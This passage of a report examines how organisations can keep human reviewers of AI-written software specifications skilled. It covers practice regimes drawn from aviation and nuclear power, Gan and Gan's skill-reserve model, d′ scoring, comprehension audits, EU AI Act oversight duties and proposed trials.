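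Time is the easiest measure of practice to record and the least informative, because an operator can complete all seven required shifts without meeting a problem. Counting repetitions is better when each one exercises the skill in question. A count of landings shows how much a pilot has practiced landing, but few landings require her to work out which of two altimeters is wrong.

A performance test measures the skill directly, but people usually know the date in advance. If they revise the week before, an annual test measures their skill after revision rather than on an ordinary day. The nurses' results show how large that difference can be, since their skills had faded within months of a course that was supposed to certify them for two years.

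*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared pilots who met the 90-day rule with pilots who didn't. Twenty-four pilots flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Eight met the rule, eight had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight had last flown 12 to 24 months earlier. Knowledge of how the automated systems work together seemed to fade more than knowledge of standard flight profiles. Skill at collecting information, combining it and estimating seemed to fade more than skill at planning and communicating.

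But half of the 24 pilots had trouble programming and checking a holding pattern, a loop that aircraft fly while they wait. Their difficulty was unrelated to how long they had been away. Meeting the rule evidently didn't guarantee competence at a task the rule doesn't count. The groups, with eight pilots each, were too small to establish exactly which skills fade. The study also can't show whether 90 days is the right limit, because no group had been away for only three to six months.

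### Practice for rare and varied errors

The reactor operators' rules are the best starting point for a thinking skill because they combine regular work with an annual test and practice on abnormal events. The hours on shift are the part least worth copying, because a specification reviewer looks for rare errors and could work many hours without encountering one.

The errors also have to vary unpredictably. In a 2013 NASA study cited by the audit, pilots faced abnormal events both in the predictable form that airlines often use in training and in a less predictable form. Their trained responses did not necessarily carry over to the less predictable events. If an exercise always uses the same altimeter fault, pilots may learn to recognise the exercise instead of learning to compare instruments. Standard exercises make it easier to compare people, so a test might include a few familiar faults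 among the new ones.

Feedback is at least as important as frequency. Volz's students practised every two weeks without feedback and stayed at about 50%, while the people who practised compressions monthly learned immediately what they were doing wrong. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that feedback explains the contrast, but people seem unlikely to correct an error that nobody has pointed out. Their own impressions aren't reliable enough, because Lubold and colleagues found that pilots were sometimes wrong about what they had done.

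The choice of interval is more of a guess. Mengelkoch and colleagues' results suggest that four months is too long for the thinking parts of instrument flying, and the nurses' results suggest the same of three months for advanced life support. Monthly practice is therefore a sensible starting point for a similar skill, but an organisation should be ready to change it. The organisation could assign people to different intervals, as Anderson and colleagues did, and see who still performs well at the end of the year.

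Under the rule for returning pilots, a pilot who has missed the 90-day limit must make at least three landings, and the check pilot can ask for more until she is satisfied with how well the pilot flies.

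## Designing a practice regime for specification writers and reviewers

Rules for pilots and reactor operators mostly set a required amount of practice. An organisation that depends on specification reviewers could instead decide what share of faults reviewers must be able to find without AI, then work out how much practice that takes. Gan and Gan provide a method for this. They also use their model to show why an organisation might let the skill fade even if its managers can see it happening.

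### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

The model deals with one kind of error at a time. Reviewers can draw on evidence that anyone would notice, on their own expertise, and on an automatic checker that sometimes fails. Gan and Gan treat these as independent sources of evidence and add them up. More evidence reduces missed errors, with diminishing returns.

Suppose a reviewer's expertise supplies two units of evidence, and she wrongly rejects 5% of sound work. By the model's formula, a third unit would raise the share of errors she finds from 44% to 56% with no checker, from 68% to 76% with a weak one, and from 99.6% to 99.7% with a strong one. The third unit takes the same amount of training in each case, so an organisation with a strong checker gains little from that training while the checker works.

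However, the organisation has to allow for the checker failing. In Gan and Gan's simulation, a working checker has a 3% chance of failing each period, and outages tend to last. People lose 15% of their expertise each period unless practice or training replaces it. Each organisation chooses the practice and training that minimise its total costs, including the harm from missed errors.

| | Weak checker | Medium checker | Strong checker |
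|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Errors found while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors found when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors found ten periods into the outage | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

These percentages rest on assumed inputs. The simulated managers foresee the loss of skill, and their organisations bear all the harm from missed errors, yet dropping practice is the cheapest policy for the organisation with the strong checker. That organisation misses 8.8% of errors in the long run, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weak checker, but during outages it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%.

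That is acceptable if the organisation cares about the average. If it must always be able to find at least half of the errors without the checker, it needs more skill than the cheapest policy provides, which raises its costs by about 15%. The other two organisations meet that standard at no extra cost.

An organisation that bears only part of the harm has even less reason to maintain skill. If it uses the medium checker and bears 30% of the harm, it finds 23% of errors at the start of an outage, compared with 50% if it bears all the harm.

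The result depends on the checker substituting for expertise. Some tools make experts more valuable, for example by giving warnings that only an expert can interpret. Gan and Gan also show that a better checker can increase the value of expertise when an organisation tolerates very few false alarms (below about 2.3%) and people and checker together find fewer than half of the errors.

An ordinary outage may not matter much for specifications, because people can often wait until the AI is running again. It would be worse if the checker kept running but couldn't detect some class of fault, such as a breach of a company rule it had never been given. The model covers such a failure only once someone has noticed it. Gan and Gan therefore recommend testing the checker regularly on new cases from current work, as well as testing the people.

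### Measuring reviewers with and without the checker

When a test mixes sound and faulty specifications, the hit rate is the share of faulty ones that a reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound ones that she rejects. The sensitivity index combines them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is about 0.52 and z(10%) is about −1.28. Someone who rejects specifications at random has a d′ of zero, however many she rejects.

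Scoring reviewers by d′, which combines their hit rate and false-alarm rate, separates skill from suspicion. A reviewer who finds 70% of faults with 10% false alarms has a d′ of about 1.8. If she becomes more suspicious, she might find 83% with 20% false alarms, but her d′ is still about 1.8. Judged only by the faults she finds, she would seem to have improved. Reviewers who lean towards approval could look less skilled than they are.

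In Gan and Gan's model, the squares of d′ from independent sources add up, which provides a test for automation bias. Suppose reviewers working alone find 70% of faults and the checker alone finds 76%, each with 10% false alarms. Their squared d′ values are 3.26 and 4.00, which add up to 7.26, so together they should find about 92%. If reviewers using the checker find only 80%, they may be deferring to it, or both may be missing the same faults. The detection rate alone can't show which, and some of the shortfall may arise because the checker gives only a pass or fail instead of a graded score.

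### A worked example of a skill reserve

New training takes time to help, so reviewers need more skill at the start of an outage than the target alone would suggest. Gan and Gan define capability as a person's squared d′ minus the score of people without the relevant training. If K is the capability that the target requires, the capability at the start must be at least

q^−(L−1) × K

Here q is the share of capability that survives each period, and L is the number of periods before new training starts to help.

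The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Faults found | False alarms | d′ | d′ squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 22% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Current reviewers | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 3.26 |
| Target | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 6.57 |
| Needed when the checker fails | 96% | 10% | 2.99 | 8.92 |

To meet the target of finding 90% of faults, reviewers need a capability of 6.57 − 0.25 = 6.32, where 0.25 is the baseline. Suppose they lose 10% of their capability each period, and new training takes four periods to help. To still meet the target in the fourth period, after three losses, they must start with 6.32 ÷ 0.9³ = 8.67. Adding back the baseline gives 8.92, which corresponds to finding about 96% of faults. Reviewers who started at exactly 90% would find about 82% by the fourth period.

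The current reviewers' capability is 3.01, about a third of what they need. The organisation could lower the required starting capability to 7.02 by getting new training or qualified help in place within two periods instead of four. This calculation ignores any skill reviewers might regain by checking without AI during the outage.

Nobody has measured how quickly people lose the ability to judge specifications, so an organisation would have to estimate the loss from its own repeated tests. If someone who stopped practising altogether lost 10% of her remaining capability each month, she would lose about 72% in a year.

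Small tests give very rough scores. With 100 faulty and 100 sound specifications, the standard error of the current reviewers' d′ would be about 0.22, using Gan and Gan's approximation. With 20 of each, it would be about 0.48, too large to reliably distinguish someone who finds 70% of faults from someone who finds 90%. But judging 200 specifications at five minutes each takes nearly 17 hours, so it makes sense to combine many reviewers' results when estimating how fast skill fades.

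### What writers and reviewers would practise

Gan and Gan suggest borrowing three parts of the reactor operators' rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and supervised work for anyone who falls short. They would base the minimum on the detection target rather than on hours. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call for rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue, and organising work so that they keep their skills. They argue for these measures but don't test them.

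Neither proposal covers what specification reviewers should do in their practice time. Evidence from other skills suggests a regime with five elements, though nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Element | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Write a specification before seeing the AI's version | Borrowed from logic puzzles and programming |
| Review sound and faulty specifications without AI, then learn the right verdicts | Tested as a way to measure skill, untested as practice |
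| Find a behaviour that meets the rule but defeats its purpose | Untested |
| Take another test after a delay | Borrowed from mathematics and medicine |
| Work under supervision after failing a test | Borrowed from aviation and nuclear power, where its effect is also unclear |

For perhaps one request in ten, the overseer would write the specification's main clauses and a few examples before opening the AI's draft. She would then identify each difference between the two versions as her mistake, the AI's mistake, or a question for the person who made the request. This would give her practice in both writing and reviewing on real work.

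People are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, according to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* found that people's later skill at logic puzzles was more closely associated with how much they kept reasoning independently than with how often they asked for help. It recommends software that encourages a first attempt, but didn't test any.

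Programmers may learn less when they skip that attempt. Ten participants in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues said they had checked the AI's code only superficially. A student quoted in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) rewrote AI code before using it, to make sure they understood it. Rewriting may not be enough, since the programmers who retyped the AI's code in Shen and Tamkin's experiment learned no more than those who pasted it. People who write a specification before consulting the AI at least have nothing to copy.

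Once a month, reviewers would judge, without AI, a mixture of sound specifications and ones with deliberately planted errors. Right afterwards, they would learn which of their verdicts were wrong and why. The experiments with robot rules tested participants' specification skill on a similar mixture but didn't give them the answers.

Research in medicine gives some support for designed exercises. Gan and Gan cite a meta-analysis by McGaghie and colleagues in which simulation with deliberate practice worked better than traditional clinical training for specific skills. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) recommends alternating between work with and without AI, and says practice must include feedback. This too is an untested recommendation.

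The best source of faults to seed in practice specifications is an organisation's own history of corrected specifications. Near misses based on known misconceptions could supplement these. Participants in the round-tables that Roychoudhury and colleagues describe expected AI agents to supply knowledge of software engineering and people to supply knowledge of their organisations. If they are right, some of the seeded faults should be missing company rules, since a reviewer who practises only on misplaced brackets may never learn to look for omissions.

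In one exercise, reviewers would have to spend a fixed time looking for a useless behaviour that satisfies a specification before they could approve it. For example, a room-booking program that refuses every booking satisfies the rule that no two bookings of the same room may overlap. Software could confirm that the behaviour satisfies the specification, and the reviewer would judge whether anyone would want it.

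Having reviewers search for bad behaviour is meant to counter people's tendency to approve. Drawing paths for a robot brought no clear benefit, but that exercise didn't require everyone to look for bad paths. The search could also lead reviewers to reject sound specifications for far-fetched reasons, so the organisation should track their false alarms.

Testing people again about a month after training would show whether they had retained what they learned, which the ultrasound residents mostly hadn't. Later tests could come every few months, with new cases each time, but not straight after a session with AI.

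An expected test gives people a reason to practise, as Victoria's technology-free paper does. An organisation could discourage last-minute revision by telling reviewers that they will be tested sometime in the next three months, without giving the date.

**Returning after a failure.** A reviewer who failed the test would keep working, but a colleague would check her approvals until she passed a test on new cases. One small test isn't enough to judge a reviewer reliably. Suppose she must find at least 17 of 20 faults to pass. A reviewer who finds 90% of faults in the long run would fail about 13% of the time, and one who finds only 70% would pass about 11% of the time. A second test soon afterward would catch many of these wrong results.

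### Comprehension audits

Seeded errors test whether people can find faults in practice material, but not whether they understand the work they have just approved. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) propose a minimum level of understanding, the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, below which human oversight stops being meaningful, and recommend regular comprehension checks without AI. They describe the threshold in terms of people's capacity to verify, ways of using AI that preserve understanding, and institutional support, but this description doesn't give organisations a pass mark for the checks.

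*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a procedure for testing whether people at AI laboratories understand the work they approve. Independent auditors choose and study a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method. They then question the people responsible in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, much like a thesis defence. The participants may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions. They get too little notice to learn the work before the meeting if they didn't understand it when they approved it.

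The people responsible must together show a deep understanding of the design, the code and how they made their decisions, and good familiarity with the results. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often nobody can. They can pass, pass conditionally or fail. If they fail, the laboratory may not release anything that depends on the work until they have fixed the problem. Repeated failures lead to stricter measures against the unit, but individuals are not punished.

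Under the marking guide, people earn marks for explaining what the specification required and what the software does. An auditor could ask the person who approved the room-booking rule what happens when a program refuses every request. Audits therefore use real specifications, including those with accidental faults.

However, the auditors don't know the faults in advance and might share the reviewers' blind spots. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that a pilot in which everyone did well could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audits missed the gaps. Seeded errors help because the examiner knows where they are. An organisation could also use them to test its auditors.

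Auditors can examine only a sample of the work. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure, because the chance that all 17 pass is 0.75^17, or about 0.8%. If only 5% would fail, a 99% chance takes 90 audits. Work fails only if the auditor notices that the people responsible don't understand it. If they didn't understand a quarter of the work, but auditors noticed only half of those cases, a 99% chance would take 35 audits instead of 17.

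Nobody has tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of 22 audits, which they expect to take about 1,000 auditor hours and 150 staff hours, not counting the work of giving auditors access. That is about 45 auditor hours per audit, so audits would suit a few important specifications better than routine ones.

### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

European law already requires some overseers to be competent. The European Commission's *Article 14* page says that providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts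 on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the duties of deployers, the organisations that use these systems. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Neither article specifies how often anyone must practise or requires a test with the AI switched off.

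Technical standards could fill in some of this detail. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two ways of checking compliance. An inspector could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer knows about automation bias, the tendency to trust AI too much, or could watch overseers at work and measure whether they notice and correct wrong outputs. The second method is much closer to a test with seeded errors, and it is more informative because knowing about automation bias doesn't reliably prevent it.

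These duties don't apply yet. The law firm Cooley explains that lawmakers postponed them in July 2026, mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. A general coding assistant usually isn't in these categories, so the duties probably won't cover most people who review software specifications.

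The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened the AI literacy duty that applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems. They must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. Lawmakers thought a stricter duty would not suit every organisation and would burden smaller ones. An organisation that wants its reviewers to reach a measured standard will therefore mostly have to set that standard itself.

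### Is the regime worth its cost?

Suppose 20 reviewers each practise for 90 minutes a month. That takes 360 hours a year, or about 1% of their working time. If they also need 150 new practice cases a year, and each takes two hours to write and check, the cases take another 300 hours. If these guesses are roughly right, preparing the material could take nearly as much time as using it. AI could draft many of the cases, but a person would still have to confirm the answers.

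The people writing the cases will also make mistakes, as contributors to Google DeepMind's Lean collection did even with expert review. A reviewer who rejects a supposedly sound specification may have found a real fault, so someone should check her reason before counting the rejection as a false alarm.

Results on the practice cases may be a poor guide to performance in everyday work, even if the reference answers are right. Reviewers who know that half of the specifications are faulty will look harder than they do in everyday work, where nearly all of them may be sound. Seeding ordinary work with a few errors would make the test more realistic, but someone would have to make sure that those errors never reached a finished product. Any such test covers only the kinds of fault that its writers thought of, so adding recently discovered faults every few months would help keep it relevant.

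Gan and Gan point out that an organisation may need little or no reserve of human skill if it can use another checker, delay a decision or suspend a service. It can also reduce the skill it needs by accepting more false alarms. In the worked example, allowing a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 10% would reduce the capability needed at the start from 8.67 to 5.84, though reviewers would have to recheck twice as many sound specifications.

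Pausing helps only if someone knows there is a problem. A second AI checker can help reveal one, but not if the problem depends on an unwritten company rule that neither checker has. A second person may be better, especially one who knows the work the program is for. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), Amazon for 90 days required two people to review changes to about 335 critical systems. But two reviewers won't provide much protection if both have lost the skill.

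Regular practice is most justified for specifications that depend on knowledge an AI doesn't have and whose faults would do serious harm before anyone noticed. When a program's mistakes are obvious and easy to undo, it may be better to fix them as they appear.

### A trial of different regimes

The larger uncertainty is whether practice works at all. Organisations where everyone already uses AI could test this by randomly assigning teams to four groups for a year.

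| Group | Extra activity for 90 minutes a month |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | None |
| Coding | Write programs or proofs without AI |
| Reviewing | Judge sound and faulty specifications without AI and learn the answers |
| Full regime | Divide the time between writing first, reviewing and looking for useless solutions |

All four groups would take tests without AI at the start, after six months and after a year. They would also review some specifications that came with comments from an AI checker, some of them wrong. This would show whether practice makes people better at resisting bad advice as well as at working alone. The tests should include kinds of fault that nobody had practised on, and the graders shouldn't know who was in which group.

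The coding group would test whether writing programs or proofs maintains specification skill. If it did no better than the group doing ordinary work, employers would have little reason to make overseers keep coding for this purpose. If it did as well as the reviewing group, coding might be the better choice, since it also produces something useful.

The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose each test has 40 faulty and 40 sound specifications, and reviewers' true d′ varies with a standard deviation of 0.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 80% of faults found, with false alarms steady at 10%, the researchers would need nearly 60 people in each group. They would need more if members of the same team had similar scores, and fewer if they adjusted for each person's starting score. Each test would take most of a working day, so people might spread it over a week.

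Organisations that haven't yet introduced an AI checker could run a different trial, which Gan and Gan propose. Teams would receive the checker in a random order, and researchers would test them without it at regular intervals. At any time, some teams would have used the checker longer than others, so the researchers could separate its effect from other changes over the year. They could also randomly assign some teams to extra training to see whether it prevents a decline in skill.

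If unaided skill stayed the same even though people practised less, the skill loss assumed in the model might be small for this kind of work. If skill fell only in teams without extra training, the training would be worth providing.

Researchers in either trial should retest people some months after the practice stops. Those scores would be used to estimate how much capability people retain over each period, a necessary input to the reserve calculation.
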